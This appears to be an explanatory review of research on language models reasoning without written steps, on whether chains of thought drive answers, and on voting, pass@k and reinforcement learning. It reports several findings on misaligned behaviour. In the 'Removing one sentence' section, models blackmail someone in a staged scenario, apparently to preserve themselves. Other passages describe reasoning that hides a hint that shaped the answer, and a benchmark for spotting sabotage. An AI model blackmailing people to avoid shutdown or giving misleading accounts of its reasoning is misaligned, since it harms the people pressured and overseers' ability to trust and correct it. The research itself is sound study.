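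Earlier work had left it unclear whether models could combine two facts without writing anything down. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained models including GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have seen the facts combined before. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Facts that appeared many times in different training texts may be easier to use in the middle of a pass than facts learned in brief additional training.

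Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) again used real facts, with questions designed so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Many questions used a number to identify a prizewinner or an American state, and some then asked for that person's birthday or that state's motto. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

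| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (best of its prompts) | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model scored at or near the level of guessing. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google provides no way to turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without this showing in its response.

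Questions are much easier when the model can look up the facts side by side than when one lookup depends on the result of another. Opus 4.5 was asked 128 times for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, and it gave the right answer, 168, every time. In another 128 attempts, it never named lead as the element whose atomic number, 82, is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. On larger sets of similar questions, it scored 86% when the answer was the sum of two recalled numbers and 7% when it had to name the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% and 36%.

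The sum needs two lookups, which can happen at the same time, and then one addition. Naming the element takes another lookup, which can start only after the addition. If the network retrieves facts about elements mostly in its earlier or middle layers, it may compute 82 too late to look up the element. This explanation fits another of Greenblatt's tests, in which the prompt supplied all the needed facts in tables, so the model had to follow a chain but not recall anything. When the problem and tables were repeated, Opus 4.5 solved all the chains of two and three lookups and more than three quarters of the chains of four. So the difficulty seems to lie more in recalling facts from the weights in the right order than in following the chain.

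Writing down the sum would remove the difficulty. Once a character has written "76 + 6 = 82", the last step is a question about element 82, which any of these models can answer in a single pass.

### Newer models and better predictors

These limits have moved quickly. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for a newer OpenAI model on 37 of the benchmarks that Ward and colleagues had used. Some of the changes from GPT-5.5 were very large:

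| Benchmark, answering without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind patterns on a grid) | 28% | 92% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle similar to sudoku) | 3% | 15% |

The post gives a rough horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, and cites a 30-minute estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that used only mathematics. Astra had nearly solved ten of the benchmarks, so its success rate barely fell as the questions got longer, and the fitted curve put the horizon at an implausible two and a half hours. To correct this, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an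 interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Other assumptions about the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

The horizon depends heavily on how many four-day tasks one imagines Astra failing without reasoning, though it is reasonable to assume it would fail them. The accuracies in the table don't rely on this assumption and are better evidence of progress. They also show how uneven that progress is. The fit that gives a horizon of 19 minutes at a 50% success rate gives only a minute and a half at 80%. When the testers fitted separate curves to individual benchmarks, the horizons ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to over two hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions.

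The prompt could account for part of the improvement, since the testers wrote a new one telling Astra not to plan or verify. They doubted that the change mattered much, and they confirmed that Astra had produced no hidden reasoning tokens. Filler still helped in competition mathematics, where counting to 500 added about 12 percentage points, twice the gain for Opus 4.5. On a set of numerical strategy questions, however, even ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points.

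Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but a network could do this in four rounds by combining neighbouring lookups in pairs, as with the swaps. Sudoku and KenKen are harder to shorten in this way, since people usually solve them by filling in one square and seeing what it rules out for the others. Both puzzles were among Astra's weakest benchmarks.

Much of the progress seems to come from pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it does so by its perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

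exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 8 means that the network is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how each stage of a model's development affects what it can do without written reasoning. It found that models built on base models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes to the architecture help too. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between the two.

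The correlation does not show what the better networks do differently. Companies lower perplexity by using larger networks and more text, and either could help a network solve problems in a single pass. A larger network often has more layers, so it can perform more steps in sequence. A network that has learned more from its text may recognise at once what a weaker one has to work out, much as an experienced chess player sees a threat without calculating.

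Astra may also have gained depth through looping. draganover cites a press report that it is a looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once per token. Looping would help with chains of facts, because a number computed too late in the first round to be used in a lookup can be looked up in the second. If the number of rounds is fixed, Astra's single pass is still a constant-depth circuit, so the limits from complexity theory still apply, but it can follow a longer chain of steps before writing anything down.

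## Does the written reasoning do the work?

In Greenblatt's test, Claude Opus 4.5 solved competition problems with written reasoning, but it could probably have answered about half of them without any. The reasoning it writes for those problems may look just like the reasoning it writes for problems it can't solve otherwise. A reader who sees sound steps followed by a correct answer cannot tell from the text whether the steps produced the answer.

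The text may carry intermediate results that later passes need, like the rows of letters in the swap problem. In that case the character works out the answer in writing, provided the network uses the words roughly as a reader would understand them. *State over Tokens*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and the text is those same tokens read as English. The tokens can do this even if the English describes the computation poorly.

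The written reasoning may instead help by steering the model towards a better kind of answer, because careful working suggests a careful author, and careful authors tend to be right. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mentions this idea in a footnote and adds that the chain-of-thought experiments of 2022 found evidence against it. If this were the only way the text helped, the choice of character would matter but the steps would not, and the network would still be finding the answer within a pass.

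The network may also have computed the answer before the character began to explain it. The character would then be reasoning only in the sense that an actor playing a mathematician is. A single chain of reasoning can mix all of these cases, so researchers change part of it and check whether the answer changes.

### Cutting the chain short

If a model already has its final answer after one sentence of reasoning, it does not need the remaining sentences to find it. Lanham and colleagues gave eight multiple-choice tests to an assistant with 175 billion weights. They cut its written reasoning after each sentence and had it answer from what was left. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On easy school science questions, where the model scored 96% without written reasoning, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time.

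A model can depend on its written reasoning without benefiting much from it. On a test of logical reasoning, cutting the reasoning short changed the model's answer more often than on any other test except algebra, yet the complete reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. The model was using its written steps, but they led it to a wrong answer almost as often as they helped.

Those chains were about four sentences long. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, two reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains before answering. They tried to predict each model's final answer from the first part of its chain in three ways. They cut the chain short and made the model answer, trained a small classifier (a probe) to read the answer from the network's internal numbers, and had another language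 model read the text and report any answer the chain had reached.

On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text indicated the answer. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually over the chain. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the outside reader improved, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged somewhat behind its internal state.

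A small network can also need written steps for a question that a large one can answer without them. On the exam, the probe could read the answer of the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, early in the chain. For a version with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

An early answer may also be a guess that the rest of the chain tests. Boppana and colleagues found that reversals and sudden realisations appeared almost only in chains where the probe showed a large change in confidence. These reversals and realisations seem to reflect real uncertainty, although it was less clear that they came at the same moment as the change in confidence.

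The best evidence that written reasoning narrates a choice the model has already made concerns decisions rather than calculations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision from a model's activations before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers shifted the activations towards the other choice, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasons for the new choice instead of resisting it. However, a single pass may well be enough to decide whether to use a tool, so these results are weak evidence about long calculations.

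### Errors and rewordings

Researchers can test whether a model's later steps use earlier ones by inserting an error into its written reasoning. In one question used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what share of the whole population own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the wrong figure, even though the question still contained the right one. It got 6% and chose the option 4.67%, although the correct option was slightly closer to 6%.

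Newer models usually repair such damage. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 competition problems that nine reasoning models could all solve and altered the models' chains of thought at five points. They inserted wrong steps, made-up facts, random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs or the start of an unrelated chain, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases, the majority of continuations were still correct for nearly every problem. For example, after a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

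So an unchanged answer does not show that the model ignored its chain. In this example, the model had to read the false claim to reject it. Recovery also took extra writing. For QwQ-32B, one of the stronger models, the rest of the chain grew by an average of 16% after a wrong step and 167% after a Wikipedia paragraph.

Paraphrasing experiments give some support to the idea that written reasoning steers what the model writes next. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording a chain made little difference, which counted against the possibility that models hide information in their choice of words. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, however, rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it kept the content. The reworded chains sounded more certain, and the models expressed doubt in about 8% of the sentences they wrote afterward, compared with about 15%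 normally. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains. The models seem to have continued as a more confident author would, checking less. Because they do this checking in writing, it is hard to tell here whether the text matters because it steers the model or because it carries results.

von Recum and colleagues also let one model finish another's chain. A weak model with 1.5 billion weights recovered on 65% of problems when it continued its own chains and on 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B about a third of the way through. In the opposite direction, QwQ-32B recovered on 97%. The opening of a good chain was worth little without a network that could carry on from it.

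### Removing one sentence

Deleting a single step rarely changes the model's answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes this to redundancy, because a model can usually recover the answer from the other steps. The model can also write the missing step again, so in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed a sentence, let the model continue, and resampled whenever the same content came back. This let them measure the effect of keeping an idea out of the chain altogether.

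They applied this to a staged scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to save themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly changed the decision to blackmail, so the stated motive looks like narration. Sentences that formed the plan had more influence on the decision.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary reasoning. Sentences that made plans or managed uncertainty influenced the answer more than those that calculated or recalled facts. The answer may still depend on the calculations. Losing one has less effect because the model can usually redo it, whereas a different plan leads to different calculations.

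Macar and colleagues also found that inserting sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had much less effect than inserting sentences that the model could plausibly have written at that point and that had the same meaning. Models often ignored or overwrote the handwritten or borrowed sentences. Earlier experiments that relied on such edits may therefore have underestimated how much the chain matters.

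Another of their experiments shows that a chain can influence later passes and still be misleading, because it can leave out something that shaped the answer. They gave a model exam questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and collected 40 chains that ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the beginning of each chain under the same question with no hint. The more of the chain they pasted, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered (the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains).

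### Wrong steps that still help

Reasoning steps are hard to check in ordinary prose, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Before the path, the network wrote a trace of A*, a standard search method. The trace listed each square considered, with the distance covered so far and an estimate of the distance left, so a program could check every step.

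Networks trained only on finished paths solved 10% of new mazes of the same kind. Networks also trained on correct traces, which record the search for each path, solved 80%. The researchers then shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the search from a different maze. Networks trained on the shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace, but they solved 83%. On a second, more cave-like kind of maze, they solved 89%, while networks trained on correct traces solved 56%. Reinforcement learning later raised the correct-trace network's score on the cave-like mazes from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

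A trace from another maze cannot contain partial results about the maze being solved. It might help by providing extra positions, as filler tokens do, or through some effect on training. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the traces matters more than their meaning. The path is also long, and the network writes it one move at a time, so it still has many passes to work on it.

The result did not carry over to arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), again including Kambhampati, trained networks the size of GPT-2 on artificial word problems with up to 15 operations. Here too, a program could check every step. In some training sets, they scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace. Networks trained on these sets learned to write similarly scrambled openings, so none of their traces passed the check.

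| Steps in the training examples | Correct answers, 15 operations | Correct answers, 20 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| First 50% of sentences scrambled | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| Taken from another problem | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. On long problems, the network did about as well as that when given steps from another problem, and slightly worse than when given no steps at all. On problems of up to four operations, the same network got almost everything right, presumably because it could solve them without the steps.

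The scrambled openings still contain the names and numbers, though in no readable order. The network may be picking the values it needs from this text, or it may be working out the first few steps internally. Either way, a text can be useful even if nobody could follow it as a derivation.

Even networks trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones before a correct answer. This happened in 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23, well beyond the training range. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had correct grammar and arithmetic but did not fit the problem. For example, if each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, a trace can add the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands and still get the right total, because both numbers are 21.

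The check is strict, so a trace can fail it and still contain a sound solution. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), which checked traces with the proof program Lean, describes a trace that failed because of a false start the model later abandoned, although its final proof was valid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that valid intermediate steps are the most direct support for a claim that a system reasons. Such steps show that the system can produce a correct argument, but only interventions can test whether its answer depended on that argument. Puduppully and colleagues did not measure that dependence in their correct-step networks, and they warn against extrapolating from such small networks to the largest models.

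### Whose reasoning is it?

Even if later passes need the text, it may not be the character's thinking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that training turns a model that can play many characters into one that mostly plays the Assistant. They leave open whether such a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking or as a computation that helps it work out what the Assistant will do. A novelist's notebook can likewise contain a character's thoughts or the novelist's own notes on the plot. Marks and colleagues expect the chain to stay readable if it represents the Assistant's thinking, but make no such prediction if it is a working computation.

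Marks and colleagues describe a case where a model's reasoning and reply disagree. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was correct, began its reply with "No", and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the model made conflicting predictions about the Assistant, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who says no to questions that look like tricks. The mismatch could also be taken as a sign that the reply does not express the views of the character doing the reasoning.

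Models are also poor at noticing when someone has tampered with their chains of thought. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the chains given to four open reasoning models, after warning the models that edits were possible. Accuracy was generally only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it was often no better than guessing even when the second half of the chain was missing. The models did no better on their own chains than on other models' chains. They apparently have no special familiarity with their own reasoning style, but they could still treat whatever text appears in the reasoning section as the Assistant's thoughts.

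A better test would look at how the network represents the reasoning section. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in an assistant's, a user's or a system message. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal numbers distinguished the assistant's version from the other two, and seven of those models could also identify the message as their own. Editing a few directions in the internal numbers removed this recognition in all six models tested. Researchers could place the same text in the reasoning section and see whether it gets the same internal mark as the Assistant's replies. If the mark is missing, the model probably does not treat the chain as the Assistant's speech or thought. Even if the mark is present, it might mean only "written by me", which would fit either kind of notebook.

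One could train the Assistant to be timid, rewarding timid replies without scoring the reasoning, and then check whether the reasoning becomes timid too. It should if the reasoning is the Assistant's own thinking, but if it is a computation about the Assistant, it could remain confident while planning a timid reply. Because the same weights write both the reasoning and the reply, timidity might spread to the reasoning in either case, so reasoning that stayed confident would be more informative than reasoning that became timid.

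## Do repeated sampling, voting and reinforcement learning add ability or only draw it out?

A program can ask a model the same question forty times and compare the answers. The sampling loop draws tokens at random, so the character's reasoning differs between attempts. On many questions some attempts succeed and others fail, so the program needs a way to choose an answer. Developers can also train a model on its own successful attempts, which makes a single attempt more likely to succeed. Both approaches can raise scores a lot, but researchers disagree about whether the training gives a model any new ability.

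### Taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Google's PaLM model got 56.5% right with a single chain, made by choosing the most likely token at each step, and 74.4% with voting. The method works without extra training or anyone judging the reasoning, but a program must be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays or proofs.

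Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the chance that one attempt is right. If 11 attempts are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(11, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 6 to i = 11,

where C(11, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts are right. For p = 0.6 this comes to about 75%. For p = 0.4 it comes to about 25%, so voting does harm on a question that the model usually gets wrong. With 101 attempts the figures are about 98% and 2%. A test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question would show no gain from voting, however many attempts the model made.

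When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick the right answer when the errors are spread over twenty different wrong answers, but it will almost always pick a wrong one when the model makes one particular mistake 35% of the time. The gain on GSM8K therefore suggests that, on many of the questions, PaLM's mistakes were scattered across different answers, as Wang and colleagues had expected.

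The attempts are independent of each other only for a given question. They all come from the same weights, so a misconception that wins one vote will usually win the next.

Voting also fails when the model hardly ever gives the right answer. When the task was to join the last letters of four words, UL2, a smaller Google model, scored 0% with either one chain or forty. Weighting PaLM's votes by the probability it assigned to each chain didn't help either. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with weighted votes and 74.4% with equal votes, because it assigned its chains similar probabilities.

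### One right answer in 256

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right once in a hundred attempts. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1% and k = 256, the chance that at least one answer is right is about 92%. On average, only two or three of the 256 answers are right. A wrong answer that the model gives 10% of the time appears about 26 times, so a vote will nearly always choose it over the right one.

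To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer among four attempts, three of the six possible pairs do not include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is one half.

A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer. Researchers can, because they have the answer key. For a user with an unsolved problem, the main difficulty is picking out the right attempt. If the problem is to write a program, the user can run tests on each attempt, and if it is to write a formal proof, a proof checker such as Lean can reject the invalid ones. In these cases, the user's success rate is close to pass@k.

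An imperfect checker can remove most of the benefit. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of the 256 attempts, it accepts on average between two and three right answers and about 13 wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted answer has only about a one in six chance of being right.

### Many short chains or one long one

Voting over immediate answers adds only the few layers of serial depth needed to count the votes. Copies of the network can all run at the same time, each answering in a single pass, with random numbers for sampling supplied as extra input. With any polynomial number of copies, the computation therefore stays in TC⁰, just as a single pass does.

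In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for a problem about routes. The model receives a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points, a starting point and two destinations, and must say which one of the two is connected to the start. A single chain of thought of polynomial length can solve the problem by searching outward from the start. But a majority vote over any polynomial number of chains, each of constant length, does hardly better than chance when the list is long. The voting result assumes the conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with memory of size log n.

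That theorem covers only very short chains. To study longer ones, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler algorithm that can look up the neighbours of one point per step. When the map is two separate paths, each L links long, the algorithm can always find the answer in L − 1 lookups. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs does not improve its accuracy.

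They also designed a map on which the short chains could in principle succeed. It has d sections in a row, each with a short path of l links and a long one of 2l. Nothing at a junction shows which path is short, so the algorithm has to guess. When there are many sections, it almost always reaches the destination with slightly more than 2ld lookups. With noticeably fewer than 1.5ld, it succeeds only if its guesses are luckier than average, and the chance of that much luck shrinks exponentially as d grows. A vote over such short searches therefore needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d. The paper's claim that one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones rests on this result, which holds for the simpler algorithm. Nobody has proved that transformers are limited in the same way.

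Small transformers behaved much as the simpler algorithm predicts. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained four-layer networks on similar maps that also had dead ends. Networks trained to write only the shortest route could not identify the correct turns, and on a map with five sections they succeeded about as often as guessing every turn would, roughly 1 time in 768. At that rate, a 90% chance of at least one valid route would require roughly 1,800 attempts. A network trained to write out a whole search, including the wrong turns, found a route every time with a single chain.

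Three open models with 32 billion weights showed the same pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they used many of those tokens to describe their plan. Extra attempts helped only once the chains reached that length. When the chains were long enough, adding attempts became a better use of computation than lengthening them. The best balance between longer chains and more attempts probably depends on the problem, and Mirtaheri and colleagues studied only this one.

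Their last experiment was a simple form of reinforcement learning. A network that had learned to write direct routes sometimes took a wrong turn, backtracked and still arrived, although its training examples contained no backtracking. They collected the chains that ended in a valid route, trained the network on them and repeated the process. After four rounds on maps with three sections, the share of valid routes had risen from 21% to 92%, and the chains had become longer. Training had made the occasional backtracking common, so one attempt could do more steps in sequence.

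### What reinforcement learning does to the curve

Developers train reasoning models in much the same way on mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method, GRPO, compares the attempts within each group. An attempt with reward r gets the score

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

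and training makes the tokens of attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. They compared models before and after this training, giving both up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In most comparisons, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the original model overtook it when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows this for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on difficult competition problems.

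| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had missed. On the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the starting model had solved.

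Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. These solutions were among the texts the base model was most likely to write, although the test used only two problems. The researchers concluded that training had made existing solutions easier to sample and had taught no new ones.

Their results include exceptions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, and three of the resulting models matched or slightly beat the base model on the new problems at 256 attempts. On MATH500, an easier set, all six were slightly ahead. These leads are small, but many of the base model's leads are small too.

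A base model given hundreds of attempts could also score by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning chains behind its rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, at least one chain was sound. On the 2024 competition, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found a sound chain for five out of six, with one unclear case. Luck is a much less likely explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass every test, and the curves looked the same there.

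It can be hard to decide whether a solution's reasoning counts as sound. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as examples, one of them to a problem about 900 residents who own up to four kinds of thing. The method and the answer, 73, are both right, but the model writes 1,924 where the sum is 2,024 and 805 where it is 905, and the two errors cancel when it subtracts. It had also failed twice earlier in the same chain and flagged both failures.

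### Better answers without training

If reinforcement learning only makes likely solutions likelier, a different way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing whole texts with probability proportional to pᵅ, where p is the probability the base model assigns to the text. They used α = 4, so a text twice as likely as another under the base model comes up sixteen times as often.

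The usual way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which raises the probability of each token to a power. This can give different results from raising the probability of each complete text to the same power. Suppose a model can write only three two-token texts: AB with probability 40%, BA with 30% and BB with 30%. With α = 4, lowering the temperature makes B the first token 84% of the time, because the texts that start with B have a total probability of 60%. Sampling from p⁴ makes A the first token 61% of the time, because AB is the most likely complete text. Karan and Du suggest that using the probabilities of complete texts helps with reasoning, where a step can look promising but lead only to poor continuations.

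Nobody can calculate pᵅ for every possible text, so a program approximates it. The program writes a block of text, picks a random point in what it has written so far, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then keeps the old or the new version by a random rule that favours the more likely one. After ten rewrites, it moves on to the next block. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per question.

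| Method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, sampling from p⁴ | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature gave about two thirds of the gain from training, and the new method gave nearly nine tenths. The new method relied only on the base model's own probabilities, without an answer key or checker, but it used almost nine times as many tokens per answer. It also beat the trained model when given many attempts per problem, and its performance converged with the base model's as the number of attempts grew large.

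For this model and this amount of training, most of the improvement was already available from the original weights. Some comparisons are less informative. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the new method scored 73% in programming and the trained model 13%, but training had raised the mathematics score only from 40.0% to 40.6%, so the trained model was a weak baseline. Similar accuracy also does not prove that training and resampling change the reasoning in the same way.

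### Why training loses rare solutions

GRPO learns from a problem only when the attempts in a group differ. If all eight fail, the mean reward is 0, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that a solution with a 1% chance is missing from a group of eight 92.3% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the weights. If those changes make the rare solution rarer still, the model may lose it before training ever rewards it.

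To test this explanation, Zhou sampled eight answers from the base model for each training problem. If all eight were wrong, training on that problem only penalised the model for drifting from the base model's probabilities. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both the first attempt and the score over many attempts compared with ordinary GRPO, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

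*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats the loss as a trade-off for higher first-attempt accuracy. In its mathematical model, the network uses a fixed set of strategies on all problems, and training multiplies each strategy's share by an exponential function of its average success. Suppose one strategy solves nine problems out of ten and another solves only the tenth. A base model that uses them 60% and 40% of the time gets 58% right on the first attempt, and with 256 attempts at each problem it solves all ten. If training raises the first strategy's share to 99.9%, the first attempt succeeds about 90% of the time, but 256 attempts at the tenth problem succeed only 23% of the time.

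Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any update that improves the average must make some problem harder. The base model is certain to score higher than the updated model with many samples per problem (large k) only under a further condition, which makes the loss fall on the hardest problems. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting towards it makes no problem harder.

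Zhou's result is compatible with this, since an inefficient training method can improve both scores before it reaches the point where one has to fall. But Liu's theorem cannot settle whether reinforcement learning creates new strategies, because it assumes that the set of strategies is fixed from the start.

### Problems with no solution to reward

A model that never solves a problem has no success of its own to learn from, but it can learn from another model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve of a 7-billion-weight model. The network could therefore gain abilities beyond those its base training had given it.

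In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined a little distillation with reinforcement learning. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The student model trained on those solutions, then went through ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion weights.

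Averaged over the models and three mathematics tests, the new training raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed 538 times to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. The new training turned 226 of those failures into successes but added 38 failures on problems that the base models had solved, leaving 350 in total.

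These gains are evidence that a model can do more than its base version does in 256 attempts, but they are weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning does on its own. Cai and colleagues compared only the base model, ordinary training and their full method, so the results don't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the choice of problems. They cite *ProRL* (2025), in which longer and carefully controlled reinforcement learning also extended what a model could solve.

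The starting scores are also strangely low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned to reason from a much larger model, yet it solved none of the 30 problems of the 2024 competition on its first attempt and only five in 256 attempts. Perhaps a length limit or something else in the set-up kept it from finishing its answers. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish them.

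Another remedy is to reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that produced a target solution about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only the final result failed to teach the model this solution, but rewarding progress toward it raised the rate to nearly 50%. In another experiment, rewards for each correct step led a model to combine pieces of reasoning into valid solutions that differed from the reference solutions it had learned from. The first result is weaker evidence of a new ability than it looks, because the model already had a 72% chance of producing the solution at least once in 256 attempts. It does show that when ordinary training fails on a problem, the reward may be the cause.

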